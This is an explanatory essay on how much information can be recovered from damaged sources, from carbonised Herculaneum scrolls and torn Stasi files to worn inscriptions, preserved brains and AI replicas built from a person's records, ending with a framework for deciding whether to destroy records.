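The signs on an Indus seal are visible, but nobody knows what language, if any, they record. With most damaged documents, scholars know the language, such as Greek, German or English, but the writing may be hidden, torn up, worn away or gone.

### The scrolls from Herculaneum

In AD 79 the eruption of Vesuvius buried a villa and its library at Herculaneum, near Naples. The heat turned the papyrus scrolls to charcoal but did not burn them up, so the ink stayed where the scribes had put it. Excavators dug the scrolls out in the 1750s. Opening them by hand exposed some texts and damaged many others. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 659 items still unopened, of which 179 may be complete or nearly complete. Those 179 could hold 21,000 to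 36,000 columns of writing. Every work identified in the collection so far survives nowhere else.

Their paper describes the first sealed scroll that anyone has read from end to end, known as PHerc. 1667. The work went as follows:

1. Photograph the scroll from all sides and make a nylon case that fits it.
2. Scan it with X-rays at the synchrotron in Grenoble. The scan divides the scroll into cubes 2.4 micrometers across and takes up about 20 terabytes.
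3. Find the papyrus. A neural network marks the cubes that probably belong to the writing surface, and a program grows a mesh along them. Where the layers are crushed together, the mesh can jump from one to the next, so people correct it by hand. This took about 25 hours for each of the scroll's 31 turns.
4. Flatten the mesh and sample the scan in a layer about 0.15 millimeters thick around it.
5. Look for ink. Both the ink and the charred papyrus are mostly carbon, so X-rays barely distinguish them. A second network looks for slight differences in texture and shape. It first learned from fragments opened long ago, whose ink shows up in infrared photographs.
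6. Give the resulting images to papyrologists, nine of them in this case.

They read the lower parts of 22 columns, with up to 12 lines in each. The text is a work on ethics, apparently Stoic, in a copy from around 200 BC. One passage warns that an inquiry will fail if we "depart from ourselves and from our own nature".

The complete reading covers only what is left of the scroll. Attempts to open it in the nineteenth century, in 1969 and in the 1980s reduced its diameter from 4.9 to 2 centimeters and its weight from 14 grams to about 6. Only 8 centimeters of its original 19 to 24 centimeters of height survive. The author is unknown, possibly because the title was in the missing upper part. Even on the surviving surface, 33 of about 860 square centimeters have traces of ink that nobody can securely decipher.

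### Keeping the software from inventing letters

A network that turns faint textures into letters might add letters that were never there, as the medical imaging software described earlier added signs of disease. The main safeguard is that the ink network processes only a square about 0.6 millimeters wide at a time, which is too small to contain a word. It was also never trained on letters, words or transcriptions, so it has little opportunity to fill in a plausible word, although it can still misclassify a crease as a stroke.

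Another scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, allowed a more direct check. In 2023, contestants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a public competition to read the scrolls, recovered several columns of its text from a coarser scan. In the new scan, the ink is visible to the eye as bright deposits on the papyrus. The Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026) reports that these deposits match the 2023 text one-to-one, so the earlier network had found real ink.

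The evidence for PHerc. 1667 itself is less direct, because its ink does not stand out in this way. The network used on this scroll also trained for five rounds, partly on its own earlier predictions after an expert had corrected them. This can reinforce mistakes, and it could introduce the expert's expectations about Greek into the predictions. As a test, the researchers kept one column out of the training, and more of its text became visible over the rounds. But nobody has an independent record of the ink in that column, so they could only judge the improvement by eye.

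The papyrologists' rules give some protection against wrong readings. They accepted a reading only if the mesh followed the papyrus closely, the letters kept their shape when the software ran again, and the readers endorsed it independently or reached a consensus. In their transcription, they put a dot under each doubtful letter and square brackets around text restored where the papyrus is gone. The translation of column 10 has "fear", but a note gives "god" as a possible alternative, because the two words differ by one letter in Greek.

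*Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes how a clearer image settled a similar doubt. Several teams had found the same eight Greek letters, *todiauto*, but the next marks could have been M or N. In November 2026 the prize went to Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill, whose image showed a diagonal stroke that made the marks AI instead. The words then probably mean "that which is in itself desirable", a phrase with parallels in Aristotle and other philosophers. Someone who knew the phrase might have guessed AI a month earlier from what philosophers usually write, but the stroke is evidence of what this scribe wrote.

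Many of the remaining scrolls will be harder to read. In tightly compressed parts, the software still merges neighboring layers or fails to follow them, and the ink varies from scroll to scroll. Angelotti and colleagues expect sharper scans to help with both problems.

### Torn files

In the autumn of 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, began destroying its files. Its staff shredded, pulped and burned documents. They tore up many more by hand and put the pieces in bags to be destroyed later. Protesters who occupied the Stasi's offices gradually stopped this, and about 16,000 bags of torn paper survived. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, now looks after them. According to the Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*, they still contain 400 to 600 million fragments from 40 to 55 million pages, or about ten pieces per page.

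By January 2026 staff had reassembled about 1.74 million sheets by hand, from some 600 containers, according to the German government's report to parliament, *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026). The restored files document doping in East German sport and the persecution of dissidents such as Robert Havemann. But the work has slowed, and the Bundesarchiv counted only about 23,000 reassembled sheets between July 2023 and June 2025. At that rate, 40 million pages would take about 3,500 years, or half as long if every sheet has text on both sides.

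Most pieces probably still carry enough information to be matched. A bag holds about 32,000 fragments on average, so identifying one fragment's neighbor takes about 15 bits. An irregular tear several centimeters long can provide far more than that, especially if it cuts through lines of typing. A correct match can also be confirmed by reading the sentences across the tear. Matching is difficult because 32,000 fragments make about 500 million pairs to compare. Small fragments are harder to match because they have short edges and few letters, and staff can mainly restore pages torn into halves or quarters.

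In 2007 a Fraunhofer institute began developing a program that matches scanned fragments, and it reassembled about 91,000 pages from 23 containers. The matching worked, but the scanners could not handle the volume, and the program never reached the target of doing 80% of the work without human help. Reassembly stopped in 2016, and the government canceled the contract in 2023. The project had cost about 6.5 million euros, or 71 euros per page. The archive then looked for a successor, but no company had a system already doing comparable work. According to the government report, a full project might cost from tens to hundreds of millions of euros. The archive has proposed a trial costing 3 million euros, but the budget has no money for it.

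Germany's central bank also pieces together damaged banknotes, which is much easier than reassembling Stasi papers. Unlike those papers, all notes of a given kind have the same printed design, which shows where each fragment belongs.

A few thousand other bags held paper that machines had cut into tiny pieces. The office then in charge of the files inspected and destroyed these bags in 1991. Perhaps nobody could ever have reassembled the contents, but nobody can now try later methods on them.

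### What a reader can fill in

If a fragment is missing, or rain has worn the letters off a stone, the reader has only the surrounding text to go on. Shannon's estimate of about one bit per letter suggests how much information is missing, but it is an average, and some letters carry much more information than others. Suppose a gravestone once read, "Sacred to the memory of Thomas Harding, miller of this parish, who departed this life on 14 March 1807." The table shows what happens if one part wears away. I assume the numbers of possibilities and treat the alternatives in the last four rows as equally likely.

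| Missing part | Possibilities | Bits missing | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ory" in "memory" | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| "life" in "departed this life" | almost always "life" | about 0.1 | 99% |
| "miller" | 32 trades | 5 | 3% |
| "14" | 31 days | 5 | 3% |
| "07" in "1807" | 100 years | 6.6 | 1% |
| "Harding" | 1,000 local surnames | 10 | 0.1% |

The four letters of "life" carry almost no information, while each digit of the year carries 3.3 bits. Grammar and stock phrases are easy to restore because any reader could have supplied them. No reader could have supplied the name and the date, so the mason had to carve them, and nobody can restore them from the rest of the sentence. The same is true of sums of money in a contract or a tax record.

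Another document can narrow down the missing text when the rest of the sentence doesn't help. If the stone also says "aged 52", and the parish register has a Thomas Harding born in 1755, he must have died in 1807 or 1808. That leaves about one bit of missing information instead of 6.6.

Longer gaps are harder to restore, even in ordinary prose. The text after a gap provides clues in addition to those from the text before it, but only a limited amount of information. Suppose it provides 5 bits, and the missing text would otherwise take one bit per letter. A gap of five letters then leaves almost nothing to guess. A gap of ten leaves 5 bits, which is like choosing among 32 equally likely readings, and a gap of 50 leaves 45 bits, or about 35 trillion readings.

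### Ithaca and Aeneas

Historians of Greece and Rome face such gaps constantly because many of their sources are broken stones. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) introduced Ithaca, a network that suggests missing text in Greek inscriptions and estimates where and when they were written. The researchers tested it by hiding one to ten characters in inscriptions it had not trained on and comparing its suggestions with the hidden text. Its first choice was right 62% of the time. Historians were right 25% of the time working alone and 72% when they could see Ithaca's suggestions. Very few historians took part, but the result is plausible because Ithaca had trained on tens of thousands of inscriptions, more than anyone can remember, and the historians could reject suggestions that didn't fit the context.

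In 2025 many of the same researchers published Aeneas, a similar model for Latin, in *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks*. It suggests missing text and finds similar inscriptions for the historian to compare. For gaps of up to ten characters, its top 20 suggestions included the hidden text 73% of the time. This fell to 58% when the model was not given the length of the gap. A place in the top 20 is much less than a restoration, because the historian needs another 4.3 bits of information from elsewhere to choose among 20 equally good candidates.

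Twenty-three historians who tried Aeneas restored texts more accurately with its help than either they or the model did alone. They considered the similar inscriptions Aeneas retrieved a useful starting point in 90% of cases, and their confidence in their answers rose by 44%.

These averages combine gaps of one letter with gaps of ten, which are very different problems, and formulas with names. Greek decrees and Roman epitaphs repeat the same phrases, so a model can score well on hidden text while doing badly on the parts that make an inscription worth reading. A historian trying to fill an eight-letter gap where a magistrate's name stood needs to know the model's accuracy on names of that length, which may be far lower than its overall score.

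### Fluent and wrong

Good scholars made confident mistakes of this kind long before neural networks. The emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, the *Res Gestae*, survives in damaged copies carved on stone. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen filled one gap with the Latin word *potitus*, so that Augustus said he had gained control of everything by universal consent. The restoration was good Latin, a surviving Greek translation seemed to support it, and historians relied on it for over a century. Then scholars identified a fragment of another copy, from Antioch in what is now Turkey, and the word on it was *potens*, which meant Augustus had said only that he was in control, not how he gained it.

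The classicist Ernst Badian used the phrase "history from square brackets" for drawing historical conclusions from restored text, which editors mark with square brackets. A model that restores texts makes this easier. If the model always offers the most probable text, its restorations will be typical of their kind, so they will be wrong wherever the original was unusual, and the errors will be hard to notice. A model trained on editions that include earlier restorations will learn the editors' guesses along with the genuine text.

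A test on hidden text can reveal such errors even when the restoration reads fluently, provided the model gives a probability for each answer. Suppose it restores 1,000 hidden gaps and gives each answer a 90% chance of being right. If about 900 are right, historians can trust its probabilities on similar texts. If only 600 are right, they should treat its "90%" as 60%. A well-calibrated model would give its best guess at the surname on the worn gravestone a probability of about 0.1%, so an editor should leave the gap empty.

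Assigning probabilities to several answers can also show a disagreement that a single answer would hide. When the researchers used Aeneas to date the *Res Gestae*, its estimates peaked in two periods, the last decade BC and, more strongly, about AD 10 to 20. Scholars have argued for both. An average of the two would have fallen in years the model rated less likely.

Even careful tests can overstate a model's accuracy. Researchers usually hide random characters in otherwise readable texts, while real damage often removes a whole corner and most of the context. The training data may also contain near-copies of a test inscription, much as samples from the same publication caused problems for models that date ancient DNA. Good calibration describes only the answers as a group, so if one restoration in ten is wrong, it may look no different from the other nine.

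### Counting lost books

Even a title can show how much of a work is missing. In the scroll PHerc. 139, Angelotti and colleagues read the title *On Gods*, Book 8, by the Epicurean philosopher Philodemus. Scholars had previously identified only the first book under that title, so they now know there were at least eight, though not what the others said.

Researchers can even estimate how many works left no trace. In *Forgotten books* (2022), Mike Kestemont and colleagues did this for medieval tales of chivalry and heroism, using a method that ecologists developed to estimate the number of unseen species. If many works survive in only one manuscript, others have probably lost every copy.

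Suppose there were originally *S* works, and the number of surviving copies of each follows a Poisson distribution with average λ. The expected numbers of works with no copies, one copy and two copies are

*f*₀ = *S*e^(−λ),  *f*₁ = *S*λe^(−λ),  *f*₂ = *S*λ²e^(−λ)/2

It follows that *f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), and both *f*₁ and *f*₂ can be counted. If 100 works survive, 40 of them in one copy and 20 in two, then about 40²/(2 × 20) = 40 others have been lost. Popular works had far more copies than obscure ones, so λ varies from work to work, and the formula gives a minimum for the number lost.

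Kestemont and colleagues counted about 800 surviving works in six languages and estimated that there had been about 1,170, so roughly 68% survive. Only about 9% of the manuscripts survive. Around four fifths of the Irish and Icelandic works survive, but fewer than two fifths of the English ones. One reason may be that copies in Ireland and Iceland were spread more evenly among the works, so fewer works depended on one or two manuscripts.

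The method assumes that manuscripts disappear more or less independently. This assumption fails when a fire strikes a library that held every copy of a group of works, or when a whole genre goes out of fashion before anyone copies it twice. The count also excludes works that people only recited.

Even a good estimate of how many works are lost cannot recover a line of them. If the missing 370 or so averaged 100,000 characters, they contained about 37 million bits at Shannon's rate, and knowing their number provides perhaps ten bits. We can learn far more about a lost work from a few quoted lines. Chaucer mentions an English hero called Wade, whose story is lost except for a short quotation in a medieval sermon. In 2025 two Cambridge scholars argued that a word in the quotation, usually read as "elves", should be "wolves", which makes the story sound less like a tale of monsters and more like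 a chivalric romance.

### Overwritten disks

Deleting a file on a computer usually just removes its entry from the directory and marks the space as free, so software can often recover the contents until something else is written there. In 1996 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann warned that a magnetic disk might keep faint traces of earlier data even after being overwritten, and suggested overwriting up to 35 times to hide them.

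In 2008, Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar overwrote data on hard disks once, then examined the surface with a magnetic force microscope to see whether the earlier data could be recovered. On a disk that had been in normal use, they could identify an earlier bit correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The chance of getting all eight bits of a character right was 0.56⁸, or just under 1%. An English court found in 2024 that Wright had forged documents in an unrelated case, so his figures deserve some caution. But the US standards agency NIST advises that one overwrite is normally enough to prevent recovery from a magnetic disk, even with laboratory methods.

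If the 56% figure is accurate, each stored bit yields about 0.01 bits of information about what was there before, or about 0.08 bits per eight-bit character. For a book of 500,000 characters, the microscope would supply at most about 42,000 of the roughly 500,000 bits required, and no amount of analysis could make up the rest.

An investigator might still be able to tell which of two known documents the disk held. If the documents differ in 10,000 bits, the right one should match the microscope's readings at about 5,600 of those places and the wrong one at about 4,400. If the errors are independent, chance would typically shift these counts by only about 50, so the readings would easily identify the document, though they could not reveal its text to someone who had no copy.

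Overwriting also works only if the new data is written to the same physical location as the old. Solid-state drives often write the new version of a file to a fresh part of the chip and leave the old one in place for a while. When Michael Wei and colleagues tested programs for securely erasing single files in 2011, between 4% and 75% of the files' contents remained on the drives.

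## Recovering a mind after death

A computer keeps its files when it is switched off because they are stored in the physical state of the disk. If memories are likewise stored in the brain's structure, they can outlast its electrical activity, and someone might one day read them from a brain preserved before it decayed. Once the brain has decayed or burned, the mind has to be inferred from letters, recordings and the memories of friends. These hold far less information than a brain and leave out much of what the person remembered.

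### Where memories are

Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, and learning changes which neurons connect and how strongly. Long-term memories do not seem to need continuous electrical activity. For some operations, surgeons cool the patient and stop the blood flow, which halts the brain's electrical activity. *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, and that people whose hearts stopped in the cold after an avalanche have sometimes kept both. Short-term memory probably does depend on electrical activity, so a preserved brain is unlikely to hold a person's last thoughts.

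Cells keep replacing the molecules at a synapse, so a memory that lasts for decades has to outlast the molecules that store it. PsyPost's *Scientists discover glue that holds memory together in fascinating neuroscience breakthrough* describes one way this could work. During learning, a protein called KIBRA attaches to the active synapses and holds in place PKMζ, an enzyme that keeps them strong. Together, the two proteins can keep marking a synapse while the cell replaces individual molecules.

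Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much information a synapse can store. They reconstructed a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, and found 17 pairs of synapses in which one neuron connected twice to the same branch of another. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. Sizes within a pair typically varied by only about 8%, while synapses in general varied 60-fold. That allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analyzed the block again with Shannon entropy and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines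 is nearly maximal* uses another method and reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits, depending on the species and brain region.

Nobody knows how these sizes encode a particular memory. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) contrasts this with genetics, where biologists know that three DNA letters specify one amino acid. The sizes may also not store everything in a memory. When hippocampal neurons get cold, the small spines that carry many of their synapses disappear, but they grow back in the same places when the cells warm up again. Something else in the cell must have recorded their locations. The Transmitter describes a wider dispute over whether a lasting memory stays at specific synapses or moves among changing groups of neurons.

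A well-preserved brain might therefore be like a Linear A tablet, whose signs are all visible but which nobody can read. The brain is more likely to be deciphered, however, because researchers can learn its code from living brains.

### Information-theoretic death

In 1992, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a definition of death that does not depend on current medicine. In the current wording of *Information-Theoretic Death*, a person is dead when the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that recovering them is "no longer possible in principle". This differs from legal death, which a court can declare for a sailor who is alive on a desert island, and from clinical death, which doctors can sometimes reverse. Cremation is the clearest example of information-theoretic death.

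Taken literally, Merkle's definition of death might never apply to anyone. If the fundamental laws of physics preserve information, the motion of the smoke and radiation from a cremation still contains the differences between one mind and another. The definition is useful only if "in principle" means from remains that somebody could reach. A person is then dead when no technology could be used to determine from those remains which of many different minds had been there.

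The loss can also be partial. If damage has erased one decade of memories and left the rest, a yes-or-no definition of death does not settle whether the person is dead. It is more informative to ask how many bits of information about the original mind the remains still contain.

A damaged brain may be more recoverable than it looks. In *Cryonics, Cryptography, and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Merkle (1994) treats it rather like an encrypted message and looks for the original state most likely to have produced what remains. Suppose ice has torn a bundle of 1,000 nerve fibers and shifted the ends. Matching one end to the right fiber takes about 10 bits of information, which the fiber's thickness, its contents and the shape of the tear might provide, as with the torn Stasi files. But if enzymes have dissolved a synapse and its molecules have diffused away, the remains may be consistent with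 every strength the synapse could have had.

### Preserving a brain

When blood stops flowing, cells run out of energy, swell and start to break down. Preservatives also become harder to deliver through the blood vessels. *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) lists several causes, including blockages inside the vessels, swelling of the cells around them and contraction of the cells that wrap their walls. These problems get worse with time, so starting preservation late leaves parts of the brain without any preservative.

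*Information-Theoretic Death* points out that synapses remain identifiable for several hours after the heart stops, and takes this as a sign that the person's memories are still there. But someone could identify a synapse without being able to tell which two neurons it joined or how strong it was.

Chemical fixation stops decay quickly by using aldehydes such as glutaraldehyde to link proteins in place. Cryopreservation replaces much of the brain's water with antifreeze and cools the brain until it turns to glass, ideally without forming ice. But the antifreeze draws water out of the tissue, which shrinks the brain and makes its fine structure hard to see. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy combined the two methods in aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. They fixed rabbit and pig brains, added ethylene glycol over several hours, and then cooled the brains to −135 °C.

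A representative of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which had offered a prize for such a method, took samples of the pig brain to check the result. The foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* reports that the synapses seemed well preserved at randomly chosen places in four slices and that the branches of neurons appeared traceable. This is good evidence that the pieces examined were well preserved, and the random selection makes it unlikely that much of the brain was badly damaged. Nobody has traced all the connections in a brain of that size.

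The original method starts before the heart stops, which the law does not allow for people. McIntyre's company, Nectome, has since adapted it to begin after death. Nectome's rat experiments indicated that preservation has to start within about 12 minutes of the heart stopping, with a blood thinner given beforehand. In a pig, the surgery took four and a half minutes, and the sampled tissue again looked traceable. A man's brain preserved about 90 minutes after death was in much worse condition. Fluid had collected around the blood vessels, some regions had received no preservative, and a neuroscientist who reviewed the images did not think the connections were traceable. The connections may still not be lost, because another method might identify a neuron's branches by their molecules even where they look blurred under an electron microscope.

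Conditions are often worse than this. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a 2026 preprint about a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died, then went three hours without blood flow. The brain was preserved with antifreeze alone. Samples stored in liquid nitrogen for four years had shrunk severely but had no obvious ice damage, and the researchers could still identify synapses and some membranes that seemed intact.

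The most direct evidence that a memory can survive preservation comes from *C. elegans* worms. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes experiments in which the worms learned a behavior, were cryopreserved and still showed the behavior after revival. One of the paper's authors ran the experiments, and nobody has independently repeated them. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with a person's 86 billion.

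None of this work read a memory from a preserved brain, but a modest test could begin to do so. Researchers could train each of 20 mice to turn left or right for food, with a coin toss deciding the direction, and then preserve their brains. A second team that did not know the directions would try to work them out from the brains alone. Guessing would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. A perfect score would show that each brain still held at least one bit of learned information, although a person's memories are far more complicated than a turn in a maze.

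### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Until such tests succeed or fail, the best available forecasts are surveys. In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 finished the questionnaire. Some specialized in the physical basis of memory, and the others had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths.

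The researchers then asked how likely a brain preserved with McIntyre and Fahy's method was to retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%. For creating an emulation, a working digital copy that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behavior, the median was 40%. It rose to 62% if someone had recorded the activity of that animal's brain cells before preserving the brain. The recordings would help with the missing code by showing how cells of a given shape behave in that brain.

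The neuroscientists' answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so relatively few were near the median of 41%. The memory specialists were less optimistic, with a median of 30% against 50% for the others. That difference could have been due to chance, but only 25 specialists finished the survey, so even a real difference would have been hard to detect.

Doctors were more doubtful. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, asked 334 American physicians about a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with the brain's structure intact down to the synapses. The physicians gave a median 25.5% chance that the brain still held a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible.

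Both surveys asked about nearly ideal preservation, so the estimates should be lower for someone who dies unexpectedly at home. Fewer than one in ten of the neuroscientists contacted responded, and one of the three researchers works for a foundation devoted to preserving people. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that the people who replied were preservation enthusiasts. The figures are still opinions, because nobody yet knows how the brain encodes memories.

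### The size of a mind

If a person's brain is gone, we first need to estimate how much information is missing. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to measure this from what people can remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, which can pick up even a vague memory. To allow for lucky or intelligent guesses, he often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

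The answer was about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, and a compact disc can hold several times that much. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten, but it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi note that the method has drawn a detailed critique, and that two later studies of memory for pictures fit Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per item.

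Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use the speed at which people take in information to calculate an upper limit on how much a person can learn in a lifetime. In memory contests, the world champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second, and the record for binary digits works out to 5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister take 10 bits per second as typical. At that rate, a person learning day and night for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the 10 bits per second figure is contested. If the brain also stores detail that people never consciously notice, the real total could be higher.

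Zheng and Meister get a far larger number by multiplying 100 trillion synapses by 5 bits each. They call this a vast overestimate because not every combination of synapse strengths would make a working brain.

| Estimate | What it measures | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | What people retain in memory tests, over a lifetime | about 1 billion |
| Zheng and Meister, learning | 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleep | 30 billion |
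| Zheng and Meister, synapses | Storage if every synapse could vary freely | 500 trillion |

By these figures, the brain has between about 17,000 and 500,000 bits of synaptic capacity for every bit a person learns. If the brain spreads each memory over many synapses, its memories could still be readable after damage destroyed a large share of those synapses, much as researchers can infer an ancestor's trait from many descendants that are each unreliable evidence. But spare capacity does not show that the brain stores memories this way. Zheng and Meister find little sign of duplicate neurons, and point out that a small stroke can destroy sight in part of the visual field.

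### What people leave behind

Suppose a woman's brain is gone, but she left an unusually rich record, with a million words of letters and diaries, 100 hours of recorded talk and a complete genome. Ten friends who each spent 1,000 hours with her will also tell everything they remember. The table gives generous estimates of how much information all this contains. The estimates use one bit per character of text, 39 bits per second of speech (the highest of Zheng and Meister's figures for speech) and Landauer's two bits per second for the friends' memories.

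| Trace | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| Letters and diaries | 6 million |
| Recordings | 14 million |
| Genome, given many other human genomes | 5 million |
| Ten friends' memories | 72 million |

The total is 97 million bits, less than a tenth of Landauer's estimate for one person's memory, and much of it is not about her memories. Her friends remember the restaurants, the weather, and many of the same evenings. Her genome influenced how her brain developed, but it contains no record of what happened to her, which is why identical twins have different memories.

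But many of her memories were not unique to her. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a speaker's knowledge of English amounts to 12.5 million bits, and other English speakers could supply nearly all of it. Old photographs would show the streets she grew up on, and the songs she knew by heart are in print. This shared knowledge is recoverable if there is evidence that she had it. As with the worn gravestone, nobody else can supply the personal details.

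More recording would help, but only with what it captured. Someone who talks for an hour a day over 60 years produces about 3 billion bits of speech at the rate above, several times Landauer's figure for memory. Even a complete recording of that speech could repeat a favorite story hundreds of times and lack a childhood fear that the person never mentioned.

### Agents built from interviews

AI can already imitate some of a person's behavior from a much smaller record. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would. The participants also took a long social survey and personality tests and played economic games, then repeated them all two weeks later.

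On the social survey, the agents matched the participants' answers 69% of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers only 81% of the time, since people change their minds or choose carelessly. Park and colleagues divided the first number by the second and reported an accuracy of 85%.

The scaling is reasonable for comparing agents, because no agent can be expected to perfectly predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But a score of 85% does not mean that an agent has captured 85% of the person. Suppose someone has an independent 80% chance of answering "yes" each time she is asked a question. Two of her own answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an agent that always says "yes" will agree with her 80% of the time, giving it a scaled accuracy of 118% (0.8/0.68).

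Much of the score also comes from predicting what is typical. Agents given only a participant's basic demographic details, such as age, sex, race and politics, reached 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points. Other tests have gone less well. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2.

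Even a perfect score would leave almost all of a person's memories undetermined. A survey of 200 questions with four possible answers each holds at most 400 bits, so a billion bits of memory could vary enormously without changing a single answer. Two women with the same opinions and temperament could answer identically even if one of them had nearly drowned at the age of nine and never told anyone. Matching their answers would not determine which woman's memories an agent should have. If someone asked the agent about the worst day of its childhood, it could give a moving and plausible answer, but the answer would be made up.

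### Kurzweil's father

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long planned to recreate his father, Fredric, a musician who died in 1970, when Ray was 22. Ray has kept boxes of his father's letters, music and other papers. He hopes that a future AI will combine these with Fredric's DNA and the memories of people who knew him, including Ray's own. With his daughter Amy, he has already made a chatbot that answers questions with passages Fredric wrote, though its choice of passage is a guess at how Fredric would have replied.

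Kurzweil has suggested that the finished replica could be more like his father than his father would have been had he lived. That may be true if the replica is compared with the man his son remembers. But the replica would not be evidence about anything Fredric kept from his son, or about his life before Ray was born, unless another trace of it survived.

People who think such plans could restore the real person rely on inference to fill the gaps. They argue that every experience changes how someone speaks and acts, and that those actions affect other people and objects. A superintelligence that knew enough about psychology and history could therefore work back from all the surviving effects to the one mind that would have produced them. Good biographers work in much the same way, and a superintelligence would surely find connections that no biographer has noticed. It might infer a good deal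 about a marriage from a hesitation in a recording or a change in handwriting.

The argument wrongly claims that only one mind would fit the surviving traces. By the data processing inequality, an experience that made no difference to any surviving trace cannot be recovered from those traces, however well the reasoner understands people. In the example of the woman with ten friends, at least 900 million of Landauer's billion bits are missing. Suppose knowledge about other people reduced the missing information to 1,000 bits, no more than a long paragraph of text contains. If the remaining possibilities were equally likely, the chance of choosing the right mind would still be about one in 10³⁰¹. A superintelligence could describe the possible minds and the features they shared, but its best single reconstruction would probably be a person who had never existed.

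A defender could answer that the reconstruction need not be exact. People forget things every day without becoming someone else, so a reconstruction that got a few childhood afternoons wrong might be close enough. Whether this lower standard of accuracy is acceptable depends on what makes someone the same person.

### What would count as the same person

*Information-Theoretic Death* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's distinction between body-identity and pattern-identity. If a person is a particular living body, no emulation or chatbot could be that person, however accurate, but a preserved brain that doctors repaired and revived might be. If a person is a pattern of mental processes, an accurate emulation would be that person. In principle, so would a reconstruction from letters if it got the pattern right, but the records do not determine the pattern.

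Many philosophers who base personal identity on psychology also require memories to have the right cause. On this view, a memory of a wedding is a memory partly because the wedding produced it, so an AI that happened to invent the same scene would not have restored the memory, just as a lucky guess at a lost word is not a recovery. A scan of a preserved brain could meet the condition, because each memory in the emulation would trace back to the original experience through the scanned synapses.

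If engineers made two emulations from one scan, both would remember the same life, but they would be two people and could not both be identical with the person who died. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is not identity but how much of a person's memory, character and intentions continues, which can be a matter of degree. By his standard, a revived patient who had lost a tenth of her memories would keep most of what matters, while Kurzweil's replica of his father, Fredric, would keep the small part of him preserved in his papers and in the memories of people who knew him. The replica might still give Kurzweil the chance he wanted to talk to somebody like his father again.

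## How to weigh the loss of something that cannot be recovered

Kurzweil can plan a replica of his father only because he kept the boxes of papers. Most families eventually throw such boxes out, and they are often right to, because space costs money and nobody may ever look inside. Anyone deciding whether to destroy something that holds information can work through five questions:

1. What does it hold that nothing else does?
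2. Which copies or close relatives exist, and how likely are they to last?
3. If it goes, how much could somebody recover from other traces, and at what cost?
4. What might people learn from it later that they cannot learn now?
5. What does keeping it cost, including any harm to the people it describes?

The number of surviving copies can change the size of the loss a hundredfold. Suppose a manuscript exists in three copies in different cities, and each has an independent 10% chance of being lost in the next century. The chance of losing all three is 0.1%. Destroying one copy raises it to 1%, an expected loss of 0.9% of the manuscript's value. Destroying the only copy would raise the chance from 10% to 100%, an expected loss of 90%.

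### The value of waiting

The fourth question is the hardest to answer in advance, but sometimes we can wait and see. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked out the value of being able to wait. Henry's example was a proposed highway around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its expected value will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind risk, because they ignore what they could learn before choosing. The gain from keeping the choice open while they learn is called quasi-option value.

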